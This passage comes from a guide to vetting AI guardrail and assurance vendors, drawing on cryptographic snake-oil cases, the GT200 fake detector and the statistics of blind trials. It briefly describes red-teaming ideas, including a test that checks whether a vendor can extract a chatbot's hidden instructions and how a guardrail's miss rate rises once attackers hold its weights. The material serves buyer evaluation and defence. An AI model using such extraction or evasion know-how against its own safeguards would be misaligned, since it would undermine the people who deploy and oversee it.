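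Ivezic also asks what else would be happening if the vendor's claim were true. Governments would pay billions for a machine that could break RSA-4096, so it would be odd to use one to sell software subscriptions. Government agencies would be rushing to replace RSA, but they were planning transitions that ran as late as 2035. A small company that could stop every jailbreak could sell its method to the largest AI developers, so a hospital can ask whether any of them has bought it.

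When a vendor says that nobody else is qualified to evaluate its product, the buyer can ask it to name an outsider whose unfavorable verdict it would accept. If it cannot name one, no review could refute its claim. Lawsuits against critics and contract terms that forbid customers to test a product have much the same effect.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The case against secret ciphers goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that a system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". All the security should lie in the key, because users can replace a leaked key much more easily than a whole method.

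Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that Kerckhoffs's principle only tells designers to assume the enemy knows the method. It is often misread as a duty to publish. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argued that open analysis exposes weaknesses the designers missed. But Bellovin stressed, in a comment reproduced in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret".

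Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, wrote that publishing a design helps when outsiders are able and willing to review it and others on the same side can learn from it. Ciphers meet both conditions. A secret design gets only the scrutiny its owner arranges, but published ciphers keep gaining reviewers. Willison (2026), in *28th July 2026*, links to work in which Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude Mythos model to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a published signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. The flaws have no practical effect on today's systems.

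Guardrails probably meet both conditions too, but publishing one carries a risk that publishing a good cipher does not. Schneier contrasted ciphers with airport security, which depends on dozens of secrets, such as passenger-screening rules and cockpit door designs, that nobody can reduce to one key. He said a company might reasonably hide its firewall's exact settings. A guardrail's weights are a similar secret. If they leak, the vendor can't just change a password and may have to retrain the model.

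By Schneier's reasoning, a guardrail that depends on secrecy is fragile, but not necessarily fraudulent. Even without a copy, attackers can learn how it works by seeing which messages it blocks. A buyer can therefore ask how much the miss rate rises when testers have the weights. The vendor can measure this privately and report only the figure. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 60%, the buyer should plan for a leak.

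Respectable organizations have used secret methods too. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, kept its Skipjack and KEA algorithms secret until June 1998, when it declassified them so that it could use them in software, according to *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1998). Schneier later wrote that the agency had kept its designs secret to deny its expertise to enemies. Citizendium's *Snake oil (cryptography)* allows only one possible exception to its rule against secret ciphers, for large government agencies with their own analysts, and few AI vendors have a staff like the NSA's. Even so, outsiders found flaws in Skipjack after its release, and Schneier could not think of any secretly developed system that had escaped this.

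George Stults, one of Schneier's readers, argued that breaking a popular method is worth a lot of effort, so attackers may not bother with an obscure one. Obscurity could help a small company whose main problem is people copying jailbreaks from the internet, but it would do little to protect a hospital that a determined attacker had singled out.

### How much a sign is worth

Schneier called his signs "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a bad product may show none of them and a good one may show several. A sign changes the probability that a product is bad, and its strength is the likelihood ratio: the share of bad products that show the sign divided by the share of good products that do. To combine signs, the buyer converts the initial probability, or prior, into odds and multiplies:

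odds after the signs = prior odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …

Suppose a hospital thinks 30% of guardrails on the market are bad, which gives odds of 3 to 7 that any given one is bad. The figures in the table are invented because nobody has measured these rates for AI assurance products.

| Sign | Bad products showing it | Good products showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the product is bad, after this and earlier signs |
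|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor won't name its outside reviewers | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Vendor announces a breakthrough | 30% | 15% | 2 | 63% |
| Vendor cites a contest that nobody won | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 72% |

None of the three signs is strong evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds by six. This fits Curtin's advice that one sign can be a marketing blunder, while several usually mean snake oil. A 72% probability doesn't justify calling the vendor a fraud, but it gives the hospital good reason to insist on a test before paying.

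Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among bad products and also among good ones. Suppose a vendor advertises a "proprietary engine", won't describe its method and has no technical paper. If each sign had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would raise the chance that the product is bad from 30% to 77%. But all three may follow from one decision to keep the method secret. If every vendor that makes that decision shows all three signs, the second and third add no information, and the chance rises only to 46%.

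Often the two signs overlap only partly. The buyer then needs the ratio for the second sign among vendors that already show the first. If 90% of bad vendors with secret methods lack a technical paper, and 75% of good vendors with secret methods also lack one, the missing paper has a ratio of 1.2. It raises the chance that the vendor is bad from 46% to only 51%.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. The same three signs in the table would raise a buyer's suspicion from 5% to 24%, or from 80% to 96%. Cryptographers had reason to start with a high prior, because Schneier's firm reviewed dozens of products a year and broke the vast majority of the proprietary systems, although the products it received may not have been typical. Buyers of AI assurance products have no comparable figure, so they should try several priors and see whether their decision changes.

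### Sellers who show none of the signs

By 2002, strong published ciphers were easy to obtain, and bad products were losing their obvious warning signs. Gutmann, in *Lessons Learned in Implementing and Deploying Crypto Software*, called the new generation "naugahyde crypto", after an imitation leather. His example was a program that encrypted files with Blowfish, a respected cipher, and a 128-bit key, but derived the key from an eight-character password with no lower-case letters. If the characters are all letters, only about 209 billion passwords are possible, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 128-bit key should have about 340 trillion trillion trillion possibilities.

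Workado's accuracy claim was also precise and plausible, so a buyer who checked it against a list of suspicious phrases would not have discovered that the score came from the wrong kind of writing.

Sellers can also learn the lists. If bad vendors in the hospital's example begin naming reviewers as often as good ones, the first sign's ratio falls to 1 and the sign becomes useless. Even before that, the absence of a sign is only mildly reassuring, since a vendor that names its reviewers would lower the hospital's suspicion from 30% to about 20%.

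Warning signs that are hard to hide should stay useful for longer. Any vendor can easily delete the word "revolutionary" from its website, but a vendor with a bad product will find it harder to produce a competent outside reviewer who will take the buyer's call and share the full report.

### Staged contests and checkable results

Encryption vendors often offered a prize to anyone who could break their product, then treated the lack of a winner as proof of security. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, objected that the rules usually gave contestants less information than real attackers would have. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for decoding one encrypted file. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly by other methods.

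The vendor also can't tell how much skilled work went into a contest. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things. Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for a competent analyst. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, and only if the analyst wins. The same objections apply to a guardrail vendor that invites the public to jailbreak its demo. A successful attack would reveal a weakness, but a week without one might only mean that no expert tried.

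Schneier's own firm ran a contest for its Twofish cipher on better terms. It published the full design and promised $10,000 for the best criticism, even if it did not achieve a particular break. Schneier still did not think surviving a contest was a good measure of security.

In 2019 Crown Sterling said it had found patterns in prime numbers that let it break RSA, but that publishing them would be irresponsible. In *The Doghouse*, Schneier identified several of his old warning signs in the company's material. Crown Sterling said expert cryptographers advised it, but the only adviser it named was a privacy researcher. It had paid $115,000 to present at Black Hat, a security conference, and later sued ten unnamed people for booing.

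Crown Sterling then announced that it had broken two 256-bit RSA keys in about 50 seconds on a laptop. Schneier (2019), in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago*, replied that keys of that size had never been secure. Commenters on his post said that a video of the demonstration showed the company using CADO-NFS, a free factoring program. Schneier told the company to factor an unsolved number from the RSA Factoring Challenge, a public list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes. He said that if the company succeeded, everyone would take it seriously, and it could keep its method secret.

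This works because finding the primes is extremely hard but checking them is easy. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260", an unfactored number on the list. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that anyone could confirm the result with one division, though Lu had then said almost nothing about his method beyond an apparent joke about pencil and paper. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, gives the factor in full, so readers can still check it without trusting Lu or understanding what he did.

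Ivezic recommends a similar test for vendors that claim to have broken RSA-4096. The buyer generates a new key, gives the vendor only the public part and asks for the two primes. The vendor can't object that its method is secret, because the primes don't reveal how it found them. The buyer can allow a month if the vendor needs time. Ivezic says no vendor making the claim has ever accepted. Passing this test would convince only the buyer, since others might suspect collusion, but a vendor can convince everyone by factoring a number from the public list. In *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?* (2023), a mailing-list discussion, one participant recommended ignoring any such claim that comes without factors.

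Some claims in AI assurance allow a similar check. Suppose a red-team vendor says it has a secret method for extracting any chatbot's hidden instructions. The buyer can put a long random phrase in its own chatbot's instructions and ask the vendor to return it. The vendor could not plausibly guess the phrase, so returning it would show that the method worked on that chatbot. Unlike giving the factors of an RSA number, this test could reveal the secret method, because anyone who can read the chatbot's logs could see the vendor's messages.

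A guardrail vendor has a harder task, because it claims that harmful messages will rarely get through. One successful attack can refute a claim that nothing gets through, but to judge whether the miss rate is low, the buyer needs results from many cases that the vendor did not choose. Even those results give only an estimate.

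## Due diligence: documents, questions and contract rights

Few buyers can afford to test every product. Due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before signing a contract, narrows the choice and shows what still needs testing. The buyer ranks the purchase by what would happen if the product failed, asks the vendor for evidence and grades it, speaks to past customers, and writes contract terms to address any remaining doubts.

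### Ranking the purchase

Buyers should decide how carefully to vet a safety product by asking how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone would notice in time to prevent that harm. Price is a poor guide. A $5,000 guardrail may be the only thing that stops a hospital's chatbot from recommending an overdose, while a $200,000 compliance platform may at worst lose some records.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires US federal agencies to do something similar before they research the market. As far as practicable, they must work out whether an AI system is likely to have "high-impact" uses, in which its output is the main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, their access to services such as insurance, their lives or public safety. A guardrail fits this definition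 awkwardly because it only filters another system's output. The hospital can give it the same rank as the chatbot it protects, unless another safeguard would catch what it misses.

Buyers who haven't ranked their risks can't tell how much evidence to ask for. Drawing on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations in parts of the sector had mapped their risks so poorly that they did not know what level of assurance they needed.

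Some guidance bases the level of scrutiny on the purchase's value instead. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, the Open Contracting Partnership's checklist for public buyers, recommends asking about "known failure modes" in an open competition. For purchases below a value threshold, it recommends concentrating on standard compliance and security documents, service levels and costs. That would be fine for a tool that sorts invoices, but it would also give a $5,000 guardrail the least scrutiny.

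### Asking for evidence

Buyers can ask for evidence that exists only if the vendor did the work, such as the worst finding from its last red-team exercise and a record of what it changed as a result. This is more useful than asking "Do you red-team your product?", because almost any vendor will say yes. The hospital can start with the seven-part claim and the test records that the FTC told Workado to keep. It should also ask which other companies' models the product contains, since those companies can change or withdraw them.

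The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies buying language models to request, at minimum, the acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. A model card is a developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests. Agencies that need more can ask for the instructions the vendor gives the model, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results and methods of its bias tests. The memorandum is about political bias and truthfulness, but a hospital could use most of the list for safety. It also warns that a reseller may have less information than the original developer, so a guardrail vendor that has built on someone else's model may not know the answers to a buyer's questions.

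Vendors also leave things out. The IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports DataGrail's finding that 63.6% of technology vendors did not disclose in their data protection documents that another AI provider was processing data. DataGrail sells privacy software, so it benefits from the alarm, and its figure is about privacy, not product quality. Still, most of the vendors in its sample left out a simple fact.

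There is very little evidence that questionnaires predict quality. A proper study would collect answers from, say, 50 guardrail vendors, run their guardrails on the same hidden cases, and check whether the vendors with the best answers had the lowest miss rates. Nobody seems to have published one. Until somebody does, a high questionnaire score should not reassure the hospital much. Written answers are still useful because, if the hospital makes them part of the contract, a false answer becomes a breach.

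### Staged disclosure and clean teams

A vendor that won't publish a document may still show it to a serious buyer. In staged disclosure, the vendor releases increasingly sensitive material to fewer people as the sale progresses.

The vendor first publishes a summary that states the claim, the overall error rates, the test date and the known limitations. Buyers who are still interested sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the test protocol, the results for each kind of case and a history of incidents. The most sensitive material, such as raw red-team findings or the guardrail's rules, goes only to a clean team, a small group that reads it and reports only its conclusions.

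Clean teams are common in mergers. Two competitors that plan to merge need to compare prices and customers, but competition law limits what they can tell each other before the deal closes. So they appoint a few people, often outside lawyers and consultants, to read both companies' data and report totals.

For a guardrail, the hospital and the vendor would first agree on the questions, such as whether the test records support a miss rate of 5% and whether a red team has found an attack that still works. They would then choose two or three experts with no stake in the vendor or its rivals. These experts would sign personal confidentiality agreements and read the material in a place where they could not copy it. The vendor could check their report for secrets but not change its conclusions. The hospital would receive an answer to each question, the experts' level of confidence in each answer,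 and a list of anything they requested but did not receive.

That list matters because the vendor decides which documents the team sees. The team may notice contradictions between documents, but it won't discover an unfavorable test that none of them mentions. It should also record the exact product version the documents describe, so the hospital can name that version in its contract. A clean team is expensive for one hospital, but several hospitals could share a team.

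A broadly worded confidentiality agreement could stop the hospital from warning its regulator, its insurer or other hospitals about a dangerous defect. The hospital should add exceptions for these warnings before it reads any confidential material.

### Grading the evidence

A test result deserves less weight the more control the vendor had over it. The scale below applies this to a claim that a guardrail misses at most 5% of dangerous answers.

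| Grade | Evidence | How the figure could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor states the figure | Perhaps nobody ran a test |
| 2 | The vendor summarises its own test | The cases may have been easy |
| 3 | The vendor hands over the protocol, cases and results of its own test | It may have run other tests and kept the best |
| 4 | An outsider whom the vendor chose and paid runs the test | The outsider may want more work from the vendor |
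| 5 | Someone the vendor did not choose runs the test, on cases the vendor has not seen | The cases may not resemble the buyer's |

A vendor can make a product look much better by running several tests and reporting only the best. Suppose a guardrail really misses 10% of dangerous answers, and the vendor tests it on 100 of them. The chance of five misses or fewer is about 6%. If the vendor runs the test on 20 different samples of that size, the chance of getting such a result at least once is about 70%. The vendor can then hand over complete and genuine records of that one test. The hospital should therefore ask how many tests the vendor ran, and get the answer in writing.

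A test's relevance needs a mark separate from its grade. A grade 5 test on research abstracts would have been less useful to Workado's customers than a grade 3 test on marketing copy. Official tests can also be irrelevant to a buyer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for ways around their safeguards but, as Raconteur points out, does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation.

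The rank of the purchase determines the lowest acceptable grade of evidence. For the overdose guardrail, the hospital should want grade 5 evidence on its own patients' messages before launch. For the invoice tool's compliance platform, a grade 2 summary and a demonstration may be enough. The Office of Management and Budget requires independent evaluations to use data defined by the purchasing agency. The data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to what the system will process in use. An agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but must monitor it closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

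### The World Privacy Forum's review of governance tools

Some of the evidence a buyer receives will come from a governance tool, such as software that scores a system's fairness. That score is unreliable if the tool uses an unsuitable measure. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 governance tools in detail and found that seven mentioned or recommended at least one of three measures that researchers had found unsuitable for many AI systems. The 38% figure that the UK government cites comes from this finding.

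One of the three was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines under which hiring is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants would fail, with a ratio of 70%. Some tools used the rule as a general test of fairness for AI systems, though it was written for hiring in the United States. The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and researchers have criticised the explanations they give.

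Kaye and Dixon mainly studied tools from governments and international bodies, not commercial compliance platforms, and they did not sample at random. Even in a random sample, 7 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share from about 20% to 61%. Their research ended in October 2023.

Their findings are still a good reason not to accept a tool just because of who publishes it. At least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools mentioned, recommended or used the same kinds of measure. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* added that some of the tools and techniques came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems the tools are used to assess. The World Privacy Forum's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use* introduces later research by Kaye on the tools in practice, but nobody appears to have repeated the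 2023 count for commercial products.

### Speaking to past customers

Vendors refer buyers to their happiest customers. Suppose a hospital is vetting a vendor that has 20 customers, five of them unhappy. If the vendor picks three for the hospital to call, all three will be happy, but if the hospital picks three at random from the full list, it has a 60% chance of reaching at least one unhappy customer. A vendor that can't share the full list might name every customer in the hospital's sector, or put the hospital in touch with a customer that left.

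Customers can describe false alarms, support and what happened after updates, but they may not have noticed what the product missed. The hospital should ask each customer whether it measured the miss rate itself and how it learned of its last serious incident.

A long client list can also come from habit. Karner and colleagues describe British policing bodies whose operations are too sensitive for them to explain their needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few companies, which have already passed vetting and have a record in the sector. Each new contract adds to a company's record, whether or not anybody has compared its product with a rival.

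### Contract rights that replace inspection

A hospital that cannot inspect a guardrail before buying it can reserve rights to learn about it afterwards. The table lists six of these rights, with terms the hospital might propose.

| Right | What it protects against | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Relying on results from other buyers' cases | The hospital may test the live product with its own cases at any time |
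| To publish | Bad results staying hidden from other buyers | The hospital may publish after giving the vendor 30 days to respond |
| Notice of updates | A tested version changing into an untested one | 30 days' notice, with both versions available and a right to keep the old one for a time |
| Access to logs | Failures that nobody can reconstruct | The hospital can export each score, decision and version number |
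| Incident reports | Learning too late of a failure at another customer | The vendor reports any serious miss within 72 hours |
| Exit | Having to keep a product that has failed | The hospital may leave without penalty if the miss rate exceeds 5%, and the vendor deletes its data |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, wrote versions of several of these rights into a standard clause for language-model contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run its own automated assessments for safety, bias and any other factor it chooses, and suspend use at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the problem.

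*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the government's contract clause. Before replacing a model, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to both the old and new versions, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The vendor must also use best efforts to provide a way to test the system as the government uses it, which is better than testing a separate demonstration copy. Neither "reasonable efforts" nor "best efforts" guarantees access. If the vendor discovers that an update has weakened the system's guardrails, it has seven days to notify the government, so users could be relying on weakened guardrails for a week after the discovery and for any length of time before it.

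The clause is weaker when another company controls the model. The vendor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava cites a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire the model on November 30. A guardrail company that had built on that model would have had 61 days to switch to another, and its customers would have had only the remainder of that time to test the updated product.

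These rights help a buyer only if it is ready to use them. The hospital needs a set of test cases before the update notice arrives, and a working fallback, such as its free filter, before it can safely leave the vendor. The logs will contain patients' messages, so the hospital also has to protect the logs.

The hospital can now write a contract term for each doubt on its list. If the vendor tested only English messages, the contract can let the hospital test Spanish ones in the first 60 days and cancel if the guardrail misses more than 5%. If the clean team never saw the last red-team report, the vendor can promise to produce it by a certain date, and the hospital can withhold part of the fee until it arrives. A warranty goes further by making the vendor pay for a failure.

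### Clauses that ban benchmarking

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmarks (measured comparisons of performance) without the vendor's permission, and others forbid customers to run them at all. Database developers call the ban on publication a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, DeWitt and colleagues published benchmarks in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle then began to prohibit customers from publishing such results. Security products have had similar terms. In August 2018, Intel released a fix for a processor flaw under a licence that barred users from publishing benchmarks, when many wanted to know how much the fix would slow their machines. Intel withdrew the term within days after public criticism.

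Vendors have some reason to worry about published tests. A careless tester can set up a product badly, a competitor can choose cases that suit its own product, and a report on a guardrail could include attacks that still work. A contract can address these risks without banning publication by requiring the tester to publish the method and settings, give the vendor time to reply, and withhold working attacks. Amazon's cloud terms partly follow this approach, letting customers publish benchmarks if they give enough detail for others to repeat the tests and allow Amazon to benchmark their products in return.

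The best-known legal challenge to a benchmark ban concerned Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. The company told customers not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent, and it had demanded that a magazine retract an unfavorable review. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the wording because it presented the restrictions as "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers into thinking that the law imposed them. The court did not rule that every benchmark ban is illegal.

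The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law, voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop people from posting reviews, including assessments of performance. It protects individuals, so a hospital that has negotiated its own contract probably can't rely on it. The safest course is to strike out any such term before signing.

Federal agencies have more protection. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the new clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, so it should override any such ban on the government's own tests. The Office of Management and Budget also forbids contract terms that stop an agency from disclosing internally how a vendor tests or what the tests found. But this rule does not give the agency a right to publish the results, so a hospital considering the same guardrail may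 never learn of them.

### How public buyers treat a vendor that will not disclose

The American guidance mostly lets vendors keep technical details secret and relies on testing. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memorandum tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies must still get enough information to judge whether the model complies with the policy. They should also make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has made procurement rules based on this memorandum mandatory across the department. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a similar compromise in the June draft of the GSA clause, which expressly excused vendors from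 disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets.

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends that buyers require vendors to disclose their models' limitations and evaluate how open vendors are about development and updates. It does not say what to do if a vendor refuses. A buyer could deduct points or reject the bid, and should announce which before bids arrive. Otherwise, a vendor that discloses little may still win on points because its price is low.

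The engineering association IEEE (2025) sells a 177-page standard for government purchases of AI, IEEE 3119, for about €167. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Buyers evaluate the vendor and its product in separate steps, so they can mark a vendor down for secrecy and still test its product fairly.

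Karner and colleagues found that demand for assurance in British defence and security came partly from the need to check AI providers' claims. One official they interviewed wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors and other outside firms to test against them, and the government to validate the result. Police forces have already outsourced accuracy and bias testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. A vendor could keep its methods secret under either arrangement, as long as it let the testers use the product.

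If a vendor refuses to share documents or allow testing, the hospital has only grade 1 evidence. For a guardrail against overdoses, that is a reason to keep the free filter and buy nothing.

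## Testing a product from the outside

A buyer with the right to test a product can learn a lot without opening it. In a black-box test, the tester sees only what goes into the product and what comes out. One day of such testing exposed the GT200, a handheld device that the British company Global Technical sold to several governments as a bomb and drug detector.

### The GT200

The GT200 was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle. Global Technical said the antenna would swing towards hidden drugs or explosives, even tiny amounts several kilometres away. Mexico bought more than 940 of the devices, mostly for its army, at roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each. According to Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*, devices of this kind cost about £2 to assemble.

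Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013), in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, describe a blind test they ran in October 2011. The Mexican army had turned down an earlier test, citing its obligations under the purchase contract, but a judge in a drug case ordered it to take part in this one. A soldier placed eight identical cardboard boxes wherever he liked in a disused ballroom. He and one experimenter then tossed a coin three times to pick a box, hid more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets in it, and left by one door before the search team came in by another. Both soldiers had signed a statement that the conditions were suitable and that the GT200 should find the sample.

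The test began with four searches in which the operator knew which box held the sample. He found it every time, which someone guessing would do once in 4,096 attempts. When neither he nor his colleague knew, they found it in 3 of 20 searches, compared with an average of 2.5 for guessing. The operators blamed tiredness, the stairs, a smell of marijuana and the lack of a trained dog. But the room, the boxes and the sample were the same as in the four successful searches, so most of these excuses could not explain the drop.

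The blinding was imperfect. The soldiers swapped roles after every five searches, so they learned how badly the test was going. They still could not have known where the sample would be next, because fresh coin tosses decided each location. The test was also small, with twenty searches. A detector that was right half the time would score three or fewer in about 0.1% of such tests, but one that was right a quarter of the time, twice as good as guessing, would score that low in about 23%. The test therefore refuted everything Global Technical had advertised, but it did not strictly rule out a very weak effect.

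Thailand had already run a similar test in February 2010. Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) reported that officials put explosives in one of four boxes and that the GT200 found them 4 times in 20, where guessing would average 5. Someone guessing would score four or fewer about 41% of the time, so the prime minister's description of the result as no different from a random process was more accurate than that of Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010), which called it worse than a roll of the dice. The prime minister stopped further purchases, but the armed forces said they would go on using the device. Civil rights lawyers told Human Rights Watch that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 had been arrested because of a GT200 reading.

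Earlier failed tests had not stopped sales either. British army engineers found a version of the device unreliable in 1999, and Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, doctored letters to claim it had been recommended. British government scientists tested it again in 2001 and found it was a fake. Some buyers had reasons not to look closely. An American inspector general estimated that the man behind a sister product had spent 75% of his revenue on bribes. Bolton went to prison in 2013. Years later the Thai army paid 7.57 million baht for another round of tests, according to The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors*.

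Demonstrations had hidden the problem because a slight tilt of the hand makes the antenna swing. An operator who knows where the explosives are can unintentionally steer it towards them, and onlookers see a sincere person find a real bomb. In a blind test, the operator doesn't know where the explosives are, so the test measures only what the device contributes.

A vendor's engineer can skew a guardrail's test results by choosing demonstration cases that the product handles well, changing the threshold after seeing what it missed, or arguing that a missed message was not harmful. A blind trial guards against this by withholding the right answers from the vendor and the product's outputs from the people who decide those answers.

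### Designing the trial

Suppose the hospital wants to test the claim that a guardrail misses at most 5% of overdose recommendations. It should start with its own cases, because a guardrail can perform well on average but very badly for some patients. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the guardrail maker Astroware AI, gives a false alarm rate of 4.3% on English benchmarks for the smaller of its two models. The rate was 68.5% on harmless prompts in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, so the English score would be almost useless to a hospital with many Tamil-speaking patients.

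If one in every thousand of the chatbot's answers is dangerous, the hospital would have to read about 300,000 answers to collect 300 dangerous ones. Having pharmacists change the doses in real answers takes less work. The hospital can then measure the miss rate on the altered answers and the false alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary ones. It should not collect its dangerous cases from the free filter's past alarms, because that filter has already caught all of them.

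Two pharmacists label every case without seeing any product's verdict, a third settles disagreements, and the hospital locks the file before the trial starts. If the hospital uses an AI model to label some cases, it should check a representative sample against human judgment. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this check for automated grading in general. It also recommends defining in advance what the test measures.

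The hospital then shuffles the cases so that neither their order nor their format reveals the answer. Writing style can also give the answer away. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a small model from the French company Mistral came first by a wide margin in an early run, catching about 97% of harmful messages. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those messages. After the researchers had another model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other product's score changed much. The researchers concluded that the small model had been recognizing the style of a related model. If pharmacists write the hospital's dangerous answers from scratch and the chatbot writes all the harmless ones, a guardrail could do well just by distinguishing the pharmacists' writing from the chatbot's.

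Buyers should also test a simple alternative on the same cases, which makes small differences between products easier to detect. The hospital can test its free filter, and it can also give a general-purpose language model a page of instructions and ask it to judge each answer. Suppose the guardrail misses 8 of 300 dangerous answers and the free filter misses 20. They disagree on 16 cases, and the guardrail is right on 14 of them. If the two products were equally good, the guardrail would be right on at least 14 of 16 disagreements only about 0.2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

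The pass mark has to allow for luck. With 300 dangerous answers, a 5% miss rate means 15 misses, but a guardrail with a true miss rate of 6% could easily miss 15 or fewer. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the hospital can accept no more than 8 misses. But a guardrail with a true miss rate of 3%, which is better than the vendor promised, would then fail more than half the time. With 1,000 dangerous answers, the limit is 38 misses, and the same guardrail would pass about 94% of the time. A vendor confident in its product therefore has a reason to help pay for a larger trial.

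### How many clean cases prove a low failure rate

A test with no failures is reassuring only up to a point. If a product fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a product passes all *n* test cases, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*, the rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance of occurring. After 300 clean cases, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. By the same rule, supporting Pieces's claim of a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free notes. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If one note failed, supporting the claim would take about 474,000 notes.

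The test cases also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten dangerous answers are much closer to ten cases than to 300. One of the sets that Waibl and colleagues used contained 9,069 prompts, all rewritten from eleven requests, of which only one was harmless. The set is a good test of how products handle rewording, but any false alarm rate measured with it depends on that one harmless request. A hospital buying test cases should ask how many originals they came from.

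### How many alarms are right

When harm is rare, most alarms can be false, as the hospital's overdose figures showed. A higher false alarm rate makes this much worse. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
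| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Let through | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. If the vendor tested the same guardrail on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, it could truthfully report that 95% of its alarms were right. Researchers call the share of alarms that are right precision, and a buyer can't assume that a guardrail's precision on a benchmark will hold in live traffic.

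The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Showing this takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. The hospital could instead send flagged messages to a second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the share of harmful messages stopped would drop from 95% to about 90%. Two guardrails with similar training will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

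Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. 4,995 false alarms may be tolerable if each one adds a sentence telling the patient to check with a pharmacist, but they are not tolerable if each one accuses a student of cheating.

### Recent measurements of guardrails

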